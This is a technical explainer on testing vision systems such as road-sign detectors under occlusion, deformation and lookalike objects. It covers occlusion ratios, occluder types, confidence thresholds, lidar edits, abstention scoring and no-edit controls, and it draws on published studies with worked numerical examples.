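If a sign takes up 4,000 pixels and a branch hides 1,000 of them, the occlusion ratio is 0.25. In an ordinary photograph, annotators have to guess the outline of the hidden part. A tester who adds the branch to a photograph of an uncovered sign knows the outline exactly, because the seed image shows the whole sign.

The score also depends on whether the ground-truth box covers the whole object or only its visible part. Suppose leaves hide the bottom 55% of a sign and a detector draws its box tightly around the rest. If the ground-truth box covers the whole sign, the IoU is only 0.45 and the sign counts as missed, even though the detector found the entire visible part.

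Published occlusion ratios are often hard to compare because some studies measure the hidden share of the object and others measure the hidden share of the whole picture. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes OccludedPASCAL3D+, a collection of pictures with added occluders, as having three levels, at which 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the object is hidden. If a car fills half the picture, a block over 30% of the picture could hide anything from none of the car to 60% of it.

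### Equal ratios with different effects

Suppose a round British speed-limit sign is 60 cm across, with a red border 6 cm wide and the number 30 in the middle. A clump of leaves measuring 15 by 25 cm hides 13% of the sign. If the leaves cover the "3", a viewer can't tell whether the limit is 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60. If the same area of leaves covers only the border, it hides 37% of the red, but the number is still readable.

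The occlusion ratio is 0.13 in both cases, so a tester should also record a ratio for each important part:

rₖ = hidden area of part k / full area of part k

With the leaves over the "3", the ratio is 1 for the first digit and 0 for the border. With the leaves along the edge, it is 0 for both digits and 0.37 for the border.

The fair expected answer also depends on the classes. A detector that only has to find speed-limit signs should find this one in both pictures, but a classifier that has to report the number can only guess when the leaves hide the "3".

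### How testers cover an object

The simplest way to cover part of a sign is with a rectangle of black, white or grey pixels. The tester knows exactly which pixels it hides, and the program takes minutes to write. But the rectangle has straight edges, a flat colour and no shadow, and the system under test may react to those features as well as to the missing part of the sign. For example, a black rectangle might look like the housing of a traffic light.

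Testers can make occlusion look more natural by pasting part of another photograph over a fully visible object that already has a mask. The original mask gives the object's full extent, and removing the covered pixels from it gives the visible extent. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) used smooth random patterns to choose which pixels to hide, then filled them with foliage, smoke or rubble cut from real photographs.

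In a rendered scene, the software calculates which object is in front, how large it looks and where its shadow falls. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) used rendered scenes.

A diffusion model can also inpaint a branch or a parked van over part of a sign. This usually matches the light better than pasting does, but the model may leave some of the sign visible inside the mask, so the tester has to remeasure how much of the sign is hidden. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,365 pictures in layers, with occluding objects that fit the scene, to test models that answer questions about images.

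The size of a cut-out placed by hand has to match its intended distance from the camera. An object's apparent size is proportional to its real size divided by that distance. A leaf 10 cm wide that touches a stop sign 75 cm wide hides 13% of the sign's width. If the sign is 20 metres away and the leaf is only 5 metres away, the leaf looks four times as large and hides 53% of the width. The nearer leaf would probably also be out of focus. A branch close to the sign may cast a shadow on the visible part, while one far in front of it usually won't. The layers must also be in the right order, since a van parked behind a signpost can't hide the sign.

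### Artificial and real covers

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared real and artificial occlusion in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*. They cropped objects of 23 classes, mostly animals, from videos in which other things often blocked the view. They trained 14 versions of several classifiers only on unoccluded objects, then tested them on images of objects with real occlusion and images of unoccluded objects with an artificial cover added.

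The best was a version of Swin, which is a transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to each other. It classified 89.4% of the uncovered objects correctly. With covers, its accuracy was as follows:

| Cover | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.0% | 59.7% |
| Pasted objects | 86.3% | 73.1% |
| Striped boxes | 87.3% | 75.4% |
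| Boxes of random noise | 87.8% | 79.3% |
| White boxes | 88.2% | 75.8% |
| Black boxes | 88.2% | 78.9% |

Real occlusion that hid up to half of the object lowered scores by 13.4 points, compared with 3.1 for pasted objects and 1.2 for black boxes. Part of the difference may come from the pictures, because objects with real occlusion appear in different and often more crowded scenes, and a crop may show more of the animal in front than of the one behind. Still, testing with only black boxes would have badly underestimated the errors on these videos.

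Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial covers are good enough for ranking models, since the order was similar with every type of cover. However, their statistical test only rules out a random order, and ViT, an early transformer, was a large exception. It came eighth of 14 with real covers over up to half of the object, at 66% accuracy, but last with each of the five artificial covers, at 36% to 43%.

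### Thirty British road signs

In its test of British signs, *Beyond Accuracy* used opaque rectangles that either rose from the bottom or lay at random positions. Each of the 30 signs had 13 versions, one uncovered and six with different levels of cover for each type of placement, for a total of 390 pictures.

Four systems, all using GPT-4o, described what each sign meant. One answered directly, two reasoned in steps, and the fourth passed the task through a chain of three specialised agents. Each system described every picture three times, giving 4,680 answers in total. GPT-4o also graded the answers against reference descriptions that two of the researchers had written. It gave each answer a quality score from 0 to 10 and separately judged whether it meant the same as the reference.

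The published counts give these results for both modes together:

| Visible share of the picture | Answers | Scored above 7 | Scored above 7 and matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 720 | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 720 | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 720 | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 720 | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 720 | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 720 | 5% | 2% |

The steepest fall is between 50% and 30% visibility. But even with nothing covered, only 60% of the answers scored above 7, so many errors were not caused by occlusion. The chain of agents also lowers the figures, with an average score of 3.4, compared with 4.7 to 5.3 for the other three systems. The last column is probably too strict. When one of the researchers checked 49 answers by hand, they accepted 17 that GPT-4o had rejected as not matching, and rejected none that it had accepted.

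The average score fell gradually as the cover rose from the bottom of the sign. With random blocks, it fell faster between full and 50% visibility. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the difference to text and symbols often being in the upper part of a sign, which a rising cover reaches last.

Geometry probably contributes too. A square block that hides half of a square picture is 71% as wide and as tall as the picture. Wherever it sits inside the picture, it hides the middle 41% of the width and height, where many signs have their symbol. By contrast, a cover that has risen halfway leaves the whole upper half visible.

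The percentages refer to the picture, so how much of the sign is hidden depends on its shape. If the sign fills the picture from edge to edge, covering the bottom 30% of the height hides about 25% of a round sign. It hides 51% of an upright triangle, the usual shape of British warning signs, because a triangle is widest at the bottom. "70% visibility" is therefore not the same test for round and triangular signs. The results also come from a single model released in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models read covered signs.

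### Lost information and distraction

Covering part of an object removes information and adds new visual content. Gijzen and colleagues separated these effects by changing the cover's appearance while keeping the hidden area the same. Their model distinguishes 196 kinds of car and was trained only on uncovered ones. Foliage and rubble reduced its accuracy more than flat grey did. When the cover was grey, maps of the areas that most influenced the model highlighted the visible parts of the car, but when it was foliage or rubble, they often highlighted the cover instead.

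The grey cover gives a rough way to divide up the loss:

loss from missing information ≈ accuracy uncovered − accuracy under grey

loss from distraction ≈ accuracy under grey − accuracy under foliage

If a model scores 90% on uncovered cars, 70% on cars partly covered by a grey patch and 55% on cars partly covered by foliage, missing information accounts for about 20 points of the drop and distraction for about 15. This split is approximate because a grey patch can be distracting too.

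*Now You See Me* (Gunasekaran and Jaiman, 2023), an older study of the same car photographs, seems to contradict this. It found little difference between covers made of random noise, a flat colour and real pictures. With 13% of the picture covered, for example, the network ResNet-101 scored between 84% and 88% with all three. However, the models in this comparison appear to have trained on covered pictures, which may have taught them to ignore the covers. Such training generally helped a lot. With 33% of the picture covered by noise, a model trained on uncovered cars scored 46%, while one trained on covered cars scored 73%.

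### Covers that blend in

A cover can also match the colour of the object or its background. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew stripes across 80 photographs of different objects. The stripes were in the same places each time and were either black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene.

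In the human test, 165 people saw a photograph for 0.15 seconds, then a second one without stripes, and said whether the two objects belonged to the same class. They were right 93.0% of the time when the first photograph had no stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes in the object's colours and 85.5% with stripes in the scene's colours. Among the three kinds of stripe, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether stripes in the object's colours are harder for people than black ones.

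Older convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. King and colleagues suggest that matching colours help these networks. But black stripes also add strong edges that the photographs didn't contain, so they may be unusually harmful. In either case, a test that uses only black covers could underestimate how well a convolutional network recognises an object behind a brown branch.

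The colour of the patches also mattered in training. King and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on pictures with patches replaced by matching colours. Its accuracy was 61.6% after ordinary training and only slightly higher, 62.3%, after training with black patches, but it reached 65.7% after training with matching colours.

### Fences, leaves and other fine patterns

A wire fence and a parked van can hide the same share of a car, but the fence spreads the loss over the whole car. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, compared such patterns on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. They tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and increased the cover from 0% to 100% of the picture in steps of 5%. They summarised each curve in one number:

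normalised area = average accuracy over all levels of cover / accuracy with no cover

For one model, the figure was 60% with small snow-like dots and 62% with rain-like streaks, but 79% with a single edge moving across the picture and 81% with six vertical bars. At about 80% cover, the bars had reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points and the rain-like streaks by 60. All the covers were grey, so colour can't explain the difference.

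The normalised figure can be misleading when the starting accuracy changes. After the researchers trained a new final layer for one model, its accuracy on uncovered vehicles rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its normalised area for snow fell from 54% to 36%. They describe this as a loss of robustness. Multiplying each normalised area by the accuracy on uncovered vehicles gives an average accuracy under snow of 30% before the training and 32% after it. The new version was therefore no worse at naming covered vehicles, and its normalised area fell because its accuracy on uncovered ones had risen so much.

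People recognize objects behind fine patterns better than vision models do. Kassaw and colleagues found that Swin nearly matched people when solid boxes hid most of an object, but fell roughly nine points further behind them with grids and slanted lines. Covers made of pieces 4 pixels wide or smaller caused larger gaps than covers made of pieces 8 pixels or wider. The researchers suspect that small pieces spoil nearly every image patch a transformer processes, whereas a large block leaves some untouched. Only five people took part in each of these two comparisons, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. A stop sign behind bare twigs may still be a harder test than one with a solid board covering the same area.

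### Transformers and convolutional networks

For several years, researchers thought transformers handled covered objects much better than convolutional networks did. Much of the evidence came from tests that deleted random patches of a picture. Ruiz and colleagues objected that deleted patches poorly imitate a real object blocking the view, and that the comparisons used outdated convolutional networks. They compared the transformer Swin with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of similar size that shares many of its design ideas.

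The Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset has 272,000 rendered pictures of 92 household objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting. One of its five parts tests occlusion by moving a bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block from left to right between the camera and the object. The other four parts vary the object's size and angle or the camera's position.

The models' accuracy was only 21% to 43% over the whole dataset of rendered pictures, compared with 81% to 87% on ordinary photographs. Ruiz and colleagues therefore counted only the objects that a model recognised uncovered, and measured the share it still recognised when they were partly covered. If a model recognises 80 of 100 uncovered objects and 60 of those 80 when covered, its score is 75%. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses.

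Swin and ConvNeXt did about equally well under light occlusion, but Swin did better when the occluder was directly in front of the object. Deleting patches from real photographs gave a similar result, and Swin was clearly better once more than half of the picture was gone. ConvNeXt did not collapse as older convolutional networks did in an earlier study, so the older networks' weakness must have come partly from their design and training, not from convolution alone.

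Swin dates from 2021 and ConvNeXt from 2022, and newer results are mixed. In the tests by Kassaw and colleagues, Swin was the most accurate model with and without real covers. On the pictures that people also classified, the best version of Swin scored 94.0% without a cover, 83.7% with up to half of the object hidden and 77.2% with more than half hidden. People scored 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0%. The convolutional network ResNet-50 was less accurate throughout but lost about as much accuracy as Swin, falling from 76.1% to 58.7%. Most of the gap between the two models was therefore already present without covers.

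The pattern of the cover matters too. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a transformer and a convolutional network that were equally accurate on uncovered vehicles. With a single edge moving across the picture, the normalised areas were 75% for the transformer and 72% for the convolutional network, but with snow-like dots they were 60% and 38%.

An earlier summary of the striped-cover experiments, in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026), reports that ConvNeXt and other recent convolutional networks were about as robust as transformers. A detector that uses a transformer therefore still needs testing, especially since all these experiments used classifiers, which don't have to locate the object first.

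### When "unknown" is the right answer

If leaves hide the first digit of a speed limit, a system that reports "30" may be right by luck. The correct output is "speed-limit sign, number hidden". Declining to give a specific answer is called abstention, and many tests discourage it. In the hand-checked part of *Beyond Accuracy*, a refusal scored 0 out of 10, while a wrong answer that was reasonable given the visibility scored 3 or 4.

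The same study suggests that some high-scoring answers were convincing guesses. When at most 30% of the picture was visible, 157 answers scored above 7 for quality, but 90 of them (57%) failed the stricter comparison with the reference. When at least half of the picture was visible, 28% of the high-scoring answers failed that comparison.

To allow abstention, a tester can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "unknown" and −c for a wrong answer. If the system's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

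p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 0, the system should always guess. With c = 1, it should answer only if its guess is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 4, only if it is more than 80% likely. When the first digit could equally well be any of five, p is 0.2, so the system should abstain whether c is 1 or 4. The rule works only if the system's estimate of p is accurate, and a detector's confidence score may not be an accurate estimate.

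Suppose a test has 100 partly covered speed-limit signs, 40 of which have their first digit hidden. One system always answers, getting 57 of the 60 readable signs right and 8 of the 40 unreadable ones right by guessing. Another system abstains on all 40 unreadable signs and 2 readable ones, and gets 56 of its 58 answers right.

| | Always answers | Can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 56 |
| Wrong | 35 | 2 |
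| Unknown | 0 | 42 |
| Right, as a share of all signs | 65% | 56% |
| Right, as a share of answers | 65% | 97% |
| Score with c = 1 | 30 | 54 |
| Score with c = 4 | −75 | 48 |

Ordinary accuracy is higher for the system that guesses, even though it reports the wrong speed limit 35 times. Accuracy among the answers given is higher for the other system, but a tester can't rely on that figure alone either, because a system could score 100% by answering only the easiest sign. The tester should also report how often the system abstained on signs that people could read, which here was 2 out of 60.

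When an object is partly hidden, the system can give a partial answer, such as the broader class "speed-limit sign" or several possible speed limits with a probability for each. It can also give a range for the position of a hidden edge. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the point where the feet touch the ground isn't visible, so the system's estimate of the distance should be less certain. Most object detectors don't produce these outputs. If their list of detections contains no sign, the roadside could be empty or the system could have failed to identify what was there.

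A panel of people who name the objects without a hint can also decide when "unknown" is the expected answer. The amount of cover isn't enough to decide this, because leaves over the border of a speed-limit sign can hide about as much as leaves over its first digit. Gijzen and colleagues showed that software can estimate from a picture how much of an object is hidden, and they used the estimate to choose between models trained for different levels of cover. A system could also use the estimate to decide when to answer "unknown", but it would still have to recognise which part is hidden, or wait for a clearer view as the car moves.

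## Changed shapes and lookalike objects

Changed shapes and lookalike objects need separate tests because they can cause different errors. A deformation test measures how often a detector misses objects that have bent, broken or lost a part but still belong to their class, such as a stop sign hit by a lorry. A lookalike test measures false detections, where the detector reports an object that only resembles the class, such as a shop's red octagonal board with "SHOP" in white letters.

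*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts an object as missed only if no predicted box overlaps it, and a detection as false only if its box overlaps no real object. This rule ignores class, so it can hide errors in tests of both changed shapes and lookalikes. If a detector labels a bent stop sign "kite", the rule doesn't count a miss. If it reports a stop sign pictured in an advertisement on the side of a bus, the rule doesn't count a false detection, because the predicted box overlaps the bus. Testers should therefore apply the rule to one class at a time.

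### How the confidence threshold links the two tests

Suppose a tester runs a detector on ten bent stop signs and ten red shop boards, and notes the confidence of the best "stop sign" detection on each:

- Bent stop signs: 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33, 0.12
- Shop boards: 0.78, 0.62, 0.55, 0.44, 0.36, 0.29, 0.21, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04

The number of errors depends on the minimum confidence that the tester requires:

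| Threshold | Bent signs missed | Shop boards reported as stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 removes five misses and adds four false detections, without changing the detector. A developer who publishes only the deformation test can therefore make any detector look robust by choosing a low threshold. The deformation and lookalike tests are informative only together, at the same threshold. One detector is better than another at telling bent signs from shop boards if it has fewer misses for the same number of false detections, or vice versa.

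The best threshold also depends on how common the real signs and the lookalikes are. If a route has one bent stop sign and 50 red shop boards, a threshold of 0.7 gives an average of 0.6 missed signs and 5 false detections per trip. A threshold of 0.3 gives 0.1 missed signs and 25 false detections. The lower threshold finds an average of 0.5 more signs per trip but adds 20 false detections, and whether it is better depends on what the car does after each kind of error.

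### Why shape edits are harder than colour edits

Software can fade a sign by changing only the colours of the sign's own pixels, but changing the sign's shape affects much more of the picture. Suppose the top 25 cm of a stop sign 75 cm tall folds back by 40 degrees. Seen straight on, the folded part is only 19 cm tall (25 × cos 40°), so the sign's outline gets shorter and its upper slanted edges get flatter. The software also has to paint the strip of background that the sign used to hide.

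The light on the folded part changes too. A matte surface receives light in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces. If the sun is in front of the sign and 30 degrees above the horizon, the upright part receives cos 30°, or 87%, of the light it would get facing the sun directly. The part that folds back is angled only 10 degrees away from the sun and receives 98%. If it had folded forward by 40 degrees instead, it would receive only 34% and look much darker than the rest. An editor that bends the outline but keeps the old shading produces a sign whose shading couldn't occur in that light.

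The sign's shadow has to change in the same way. If the top folds all the way forward and down, the image also has to show bare metal from the back of the sign, which isn't visible in the seed image. Objects that stand on the ground have to keep touching it. A car that has lost a wheel sinks at that corner, so software that only erases the wheel leaves part of the car floating. If a detector misses that car, the tester can't tell whether the missing wheel or the impossible pose caused the error.

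A tester can avoid many of these problems by deforming a 3D model of the object and having rendering software calculate the outline, shading and shadow. But the object is then rendered rather than photographed, so for a fair comparison the tester also has to render the undeformed model in the same place.

### Changing the lidar data as well

On a vehicle with lidar, the points that its laser pulses record must also change to match the camera image. Otherwise, a system that uses both sensors may fail because the camera shows a bent sign and the lidar shows a flat one, a mismatch that a real bent sign would not cause.

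In the example, the sign's top edge moves back by 16 cm (25 × sin 40°), so the lidar points there have to move back by the same distance. Whether the bend is detectable also depends on how many points fall on the sign. At 20 metres, a sign 75 cm wide spans about 2.1 degrees. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically places roughly 10 by 5 points on it. At 40 metres, there are only about 13 points, and a small bend may not show clearly.

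Gao and colleagues built a tool that keeps camera and lidar data consistent when it adds an object to a real recording. A segmentation model finds the lidar points that belong to the road, and the tool reconstructs the road surface from them. It then places a 3D model, such as a car, on the road with a plausible heading, rejecting any position where it would collide with something. A virtual camera and lidar with the same settings as the real ones record the object. The tool traces each laser beam in a straight line to find where it hits. Finally, it works out which objects hide others and merges the results with the original recording.

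Gao and colleagues tested three systems that combine camera and lidar, one that uses only a camera and one that uses only lidar. They found hundreds of errors, and retraining with the generated tests raised average precision by 24% on average. The tests put ordinary objects in new places, so they don't measure how the systems handle damaged objects. But the same steps would work with a deformed 3D model.

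How a system combines its sensors affects what such a test can reveal. In late fusion, the system merges separate detections from the camera and the lidar, so the lidar may find a bent sign that the camera misses. In one common form of weak fusion, the camera's boxes determine which lidar points the system examines, so if the camera misses the sign, the system never examines the sign's lidar points.

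A tool presented in 2023 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, alters real lidar recordings under rules meant to keep them realistic and automatically works out the expected answers. Its developers made more than 50,000 tests for five lidar systems and report that it found potentially dangerous errors with few false alarms. *Artifact* (2023), the public release of the tool, includes versions of the tested systems, so other researchers can repeat the tests or add their own alterations.

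Simulated lidar still differs from real lidar. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) reports that some real pulses never return, some return more than once, and some points appear where there is no surface. Simulations can also have the wrong geometry or material. A simulated bent sign in a real recording may therefore look unusual to the system for reasons other than the bend, which is another reason to also test a simulated undamaged sign.

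Lidar does offer a convenient scale of severity for changes of shape. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a test of six lidar detectors, uses the Hausdorff distance, among other measures. To calculate it, software finds the nearest altered point for every original point, and the nearest original point for every altered one. The largest of all these distances is the result:

H(A, B) = max( maxₐ min_b |a − b| , max_b minₐ |b − a| )

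Here A and B are the original and altered sets of points, and a and b are points in each. For the folded sign, H is about 16 cm if the points are dense enough. One stray point a metre away would raise H to a metre, so a tester should also report an average, such as the Chamfer distance. Neither measure shows whether people would still recognise the sign.

*SHIFT3D* (2023) describes earlier attacks on lidar, including 3D-printed objects and a shape that hid a vehicle from detection when researchers added it on top of the vehicle in recorded data. Another attack produced objects that deceived camera and lidar together, so using two sensors doesn't guarantee that one will correct the other. Researchers searched for shapes that cause errors, so these attacks are weak evidence of how dents from ordinary collisions would affect detection.

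### Texture and shape in older and newer models

A model that recognises objects mainly by their surface should cope well with a bent sign whose paint is intact, but it may mistake anything with the same colours and pattern for the sign. A model that relies on the outline should handle such lookalikes better and the bent sign worse. How much a model relies on shape or texture therefore helps to predict which of the two tests it will do worse on.

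Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture, while people favoured shape. Their test pictures gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. This result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) report that models trained on large collections of images with text, such as CLIP, recognise shapes better. They also criticise the older test pictures because the texture-transfer software damaged the shapes, and people could not recognise many of the resulting pictures.

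Hemmat and colleagues built a test of about 32,500 pictures in which a diffusion model arranged the parts of a scene into a familiar shape. For example, the houses and trees of a village might together form the outline of an animal. People shown a sample of the pictures named the shapes correctly 96% to 97% of the time. Most of the vision-language models tested identified only 10% to 30% of the shapes and were better at naming the scene.

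These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the people had seen worked examples, so the gap doesn't measure how far today's models are behind people. The test also differs from recognising a damaged object. A village in the shape of a cat contains no cat, and a driving system that reported one would be wrong. The models failed because the task was to name the hidden shape, but not reporting that shape would help them in a lookalike test.

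### An unfamiliar object, altered step by step

Psychologists often teach people a made-up word, such as "dax", for an unfamiliar object and then ask which other objects it applies to. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, used this method to compare people with vision-language models. They generated pictures of 90 objects: 30 familiar ones, 30 combinations such as a boar merged with a toaster, and 30 entirely new ones. They then altered each object in eleven ways, including changes to its shape, parts, texture and colour, in up to 20 steps. The software made each step by editing the previous picture, so the changes built up.

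Five models and 30 people compared an original picture, labelled with a made-up name, with an altered version. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the name could apply to both. The people gave 2,400 ratings for 800 pairs. Both the models and the people were most sensitive to changes in an object's parts and shape, while changes of colour or background made little difference to most models. The Geirhos result therefore doesn't describe these models well.

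However, the models accepted much larger changes than people did. After ten steps of deforming an object or removing parts, people's average rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. A model with this pattern would mistake lookalikes for road signs rather than miss bent signs.

Part of the difference may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. Its most common answer was 3, but in 30% of cases it answered 6, meaning it agreed that the two could share a name. A test that asks a model "Is this a stop sign?" should therefore include plenty of objects for which the answer is no.

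The quality of the edits also limits the results. The researchers checked 100 of the more complex edits by hand and found 18 faulty. An error at step 3 carries over into every later step. The models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4o Mini, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

People were much more willing to keep the name of a familiar object than of a new one. By the final step, their ratings for new objects were about two points lower. The researchers link this to a belief that familiar objects have a fixed identity beneath their appearance. But they found that the image generator had more trouble altering familiar objects, so those objects may have changed less at each step. In either case, a tester can't use experiments with invented objects to set the limit for a bent stop sign, and needs a panel to judge bent stop signs.

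### Objects with another object's surface

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, created lookalikes by editing photographs without changing the object's outline. They tested segmentation models that receive a word and outline the matching object. In one picture, a suitcase has a giraffe's pattern, and a model should outline it for "suitcase" but return nothing for "giraffe". Other edits change the object's material, so that a dove becomes an amethyst sculpture, for which the correct name is "amethyst crystal" rather than "living dove".

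The benchmark has 2,146 pictures: 1,111 with a changed surface, 442 with a changed material and 593 with a changed background. Image-editing software produced 48,423 candidates, and about one in 23 passed several rounds of human review. At least two of three reviewers had to agree that an edit was reliable and that the names were right.

A model accepted a name if its confidence reached a threshold, which was 0.5 for SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta. The main results were as follows:

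| System | Wrong name accepted, new surface | Right name accepted, new surface | Wrong name accepted, new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | about 88% | 66.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | about 91% | 62.7% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | about 94% | 89.6% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | about 58% | 63.3% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | almost 100% | 99.3% |
| SAM 3 checked by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | about 99% | 29.2% |

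(The middle column is calculated from the correlation scores in the paper. It counts an outline anywhere in the picture, even if it is on the wrong object.)

The table shows the threshold trade-off in real systems. OpenSeeD accepted a wrong name for 1.1% of the objects with a new surface, the best result in that column, but it rejected the right name for about 40%. Grounded SAM 2 accepted almost all names, both right and wrong.

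SAM 3 rarely mistook a giraffe-patterned suitcase for a giraffe. But when the shape stayed and the material changed, it accepted the wrong name in 66.3% of cases and the right one in only about 42%. It seems to rely more on outline than on surface, whereas the early networks did the opposite. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups use different kinds of names. Many people would call a dove made of amethyst a dove, so the error depends on the word "living", which a segmentation model may largely ignore.

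GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, reduced the 66.3% to 29.2% when it checked SAM 3's outlines. With changed backgrounds, however, SAM 3 with this check accepted wrong names more often than SAM 3 alone (12.0% compared with 7.9%).

When a car's vision system mistakes a lookalike for a real lorry, the danger depends on what the lookalike is made of. Braking for a lorry-shaped cloud could cause a crash. Mistaking a concrete sculpture of a lorry for a real one matters less, because the car must avoid it either way. A lookalike test that only checks the name would treat both errors as equal.

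### A decorative board read as a direction sign

Lookalikes also cause errors in unedited images. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a sign-recognition system on video from Indian roads. One model finds anything that looks like a sign, and a second assigns it to one of 41 classes. In one frame, the system classified a large decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence. The board had the colour, proportions and white lettering of a real direction sign.

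Raising the confidence threshold above 89% would reject the decorative board, but it would also remove many correct answers. In the researchers' examples from dense traffic, the system classified real signs with confidences of 80% to 95%. The higher threshold would also reject two real direction boards with unfamiliar designs from the same video as the decorative one, which scored only 50% and 52%.

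The system's memory can make such an error last. To stop labels from flickering, the software keeps the last five classifications of each sign. It locks a label that appears at least three times with an average confidence above 60%. Another label can replace it only if it also appears at least three times and its average confidence is more than 5 points higher. If the decorative board scored 89% in several frames, a competing label would need more than 94%. The answer "unknown" can't replace a locked label.

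Locking is useful overall, and together with the voting it raised accuracy in dense traffic from 64.75% to 75.33%. But it can also make a mistake about a lookalike last, which a test on single photographs would not reveal. Mishra and colleagues describe what the rules would do with the board, but don't report how long the wrong label lasted.

The system handled some lookalikes correctly. In one case, raindrops on the lens spread a car's brake light into a red disc. The first model identified the disc as a sign, but the second labelled it "unknown". The second model also labelled a direction board of an unfamiliar design "unknown", with a confidence of 91%. On the video with unfamiliar signs, however, the system labelled only 37% of the signs correctly.

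The decorative board is a single case, so it can't show how often such errors occur, but it would make a good seed image. A tester could repaint the board green, remove its text or make it round, one change at a time, and measure the model's confidence after each edit. If the confidence fell sharply only when the text was removed, the text would be the likely cause of the error.

### Where a class ends

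Deformation and lookalike tests both require a decision about which objects belong to the class. A bent stop sign belongs as long as people can identify it. If a collision also turns the sign to face a road where drivers don't have to stop, it is still a stop sign, even though it doesn't apply to the drivers who see it. A stop sign too faded to be legally binding also stays in the class.

Traffic lights on the back of a lorry raise the same problem. They are real traffic lights being delivered to a junction, so a detector should report them, even though a car should not obey them. A stop sign printed in an advertisement on a bus is only a picture, but one on the folding arm of an American school bus is real, and drivers have to obey it when the arm is out. A rule to ignore every sign on a bus would therefore be dangerous.

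Recording what an object is separately from whether it governs the driver gives these labels:

| Object | Member of the class? | Governs the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Bent stop sign at a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Stop sign turned to face another road | Yes | No |
| Traffic lights carried on a lorry | Yes | No |
| Stop sign on a school bus's extended arm | Yes | Yes |
| Stop sign printed on a bus | No, a picture of one | No |
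| Red octagonal shop board | No | No |

If each object has only one label, the same output can count as a success or a failure, depending on what the label describes. For example, a detector might report 90 of 100 traffic lights carried on lorries. The tester would record a recall of 90% if the labels cover all traffic lights, but 90 false detections if they cover only lights that drivers must obey.

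The two questions also need different information. A single photograph often shows what an object is, but it may not show whether a traffic light is moving along with a lorry. Video can show this movement, and lidar can show that a printed sign lies flat against the side of a bus. A system that sees only a close crop of the printed sign has no information about motion or depth, so it can't fairly be expected to tell the picture from a real sign.

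Some objects don't fit neatly into any class. An Uber test car classified a person pushing a bicycle in several different ways before its fatal crash in 2018. If a panel splits between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a tester can accept either answer or use a broader class such as "person on the road". The system would still fail if it reported nothing, because everyone on the panel would agree that somebody is there.

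## Whether a failure on an edited image is a real weakness

Suppose a detector finds a stop sign in a photograph but misses it in a copy edited to make the paint look faded. A tester who concludes that the detector has a weakness with faded signs makes three claims: that the detector failed on the copy, that the fading caused the failure, and that real fading would cause it too. A single miss supports only the first claim.

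A detector that misses an object only in the edited copy may not be especially sensitive to that edit. If its confidence was 0.52 on the original and 0.49 on the copy, a threshold of 0.5 turns a tiny change into a miss, and saving the file again might have had the same effect. Testers should therefore record how far the confidence moved as well as whether it crossed the threshold. Vision-language models often generate answers partly at random, so testers should ask the same question several times about each image.

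### The no-edit control

Editing software usually changes more than the tester intends. Latent diffusion models can blur small lettering when they compress a picture and convert it back to pixels, and pasting can leave visible edges. The tester measures the effect of these unintended changes with a no-edit control, a copy that goes through the same software with no intended change. For the faded sign, the software masks the sign, removes it and redraws it in its original red, using the same settings as for the faded version.

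Here is an invented example with 500 photographs, each showing one stop sign:

| Version of the photographs | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| As taken | 10 |
| Re-synthesised without change | 25 |
| Re-synthesised with faded paint | 60 |

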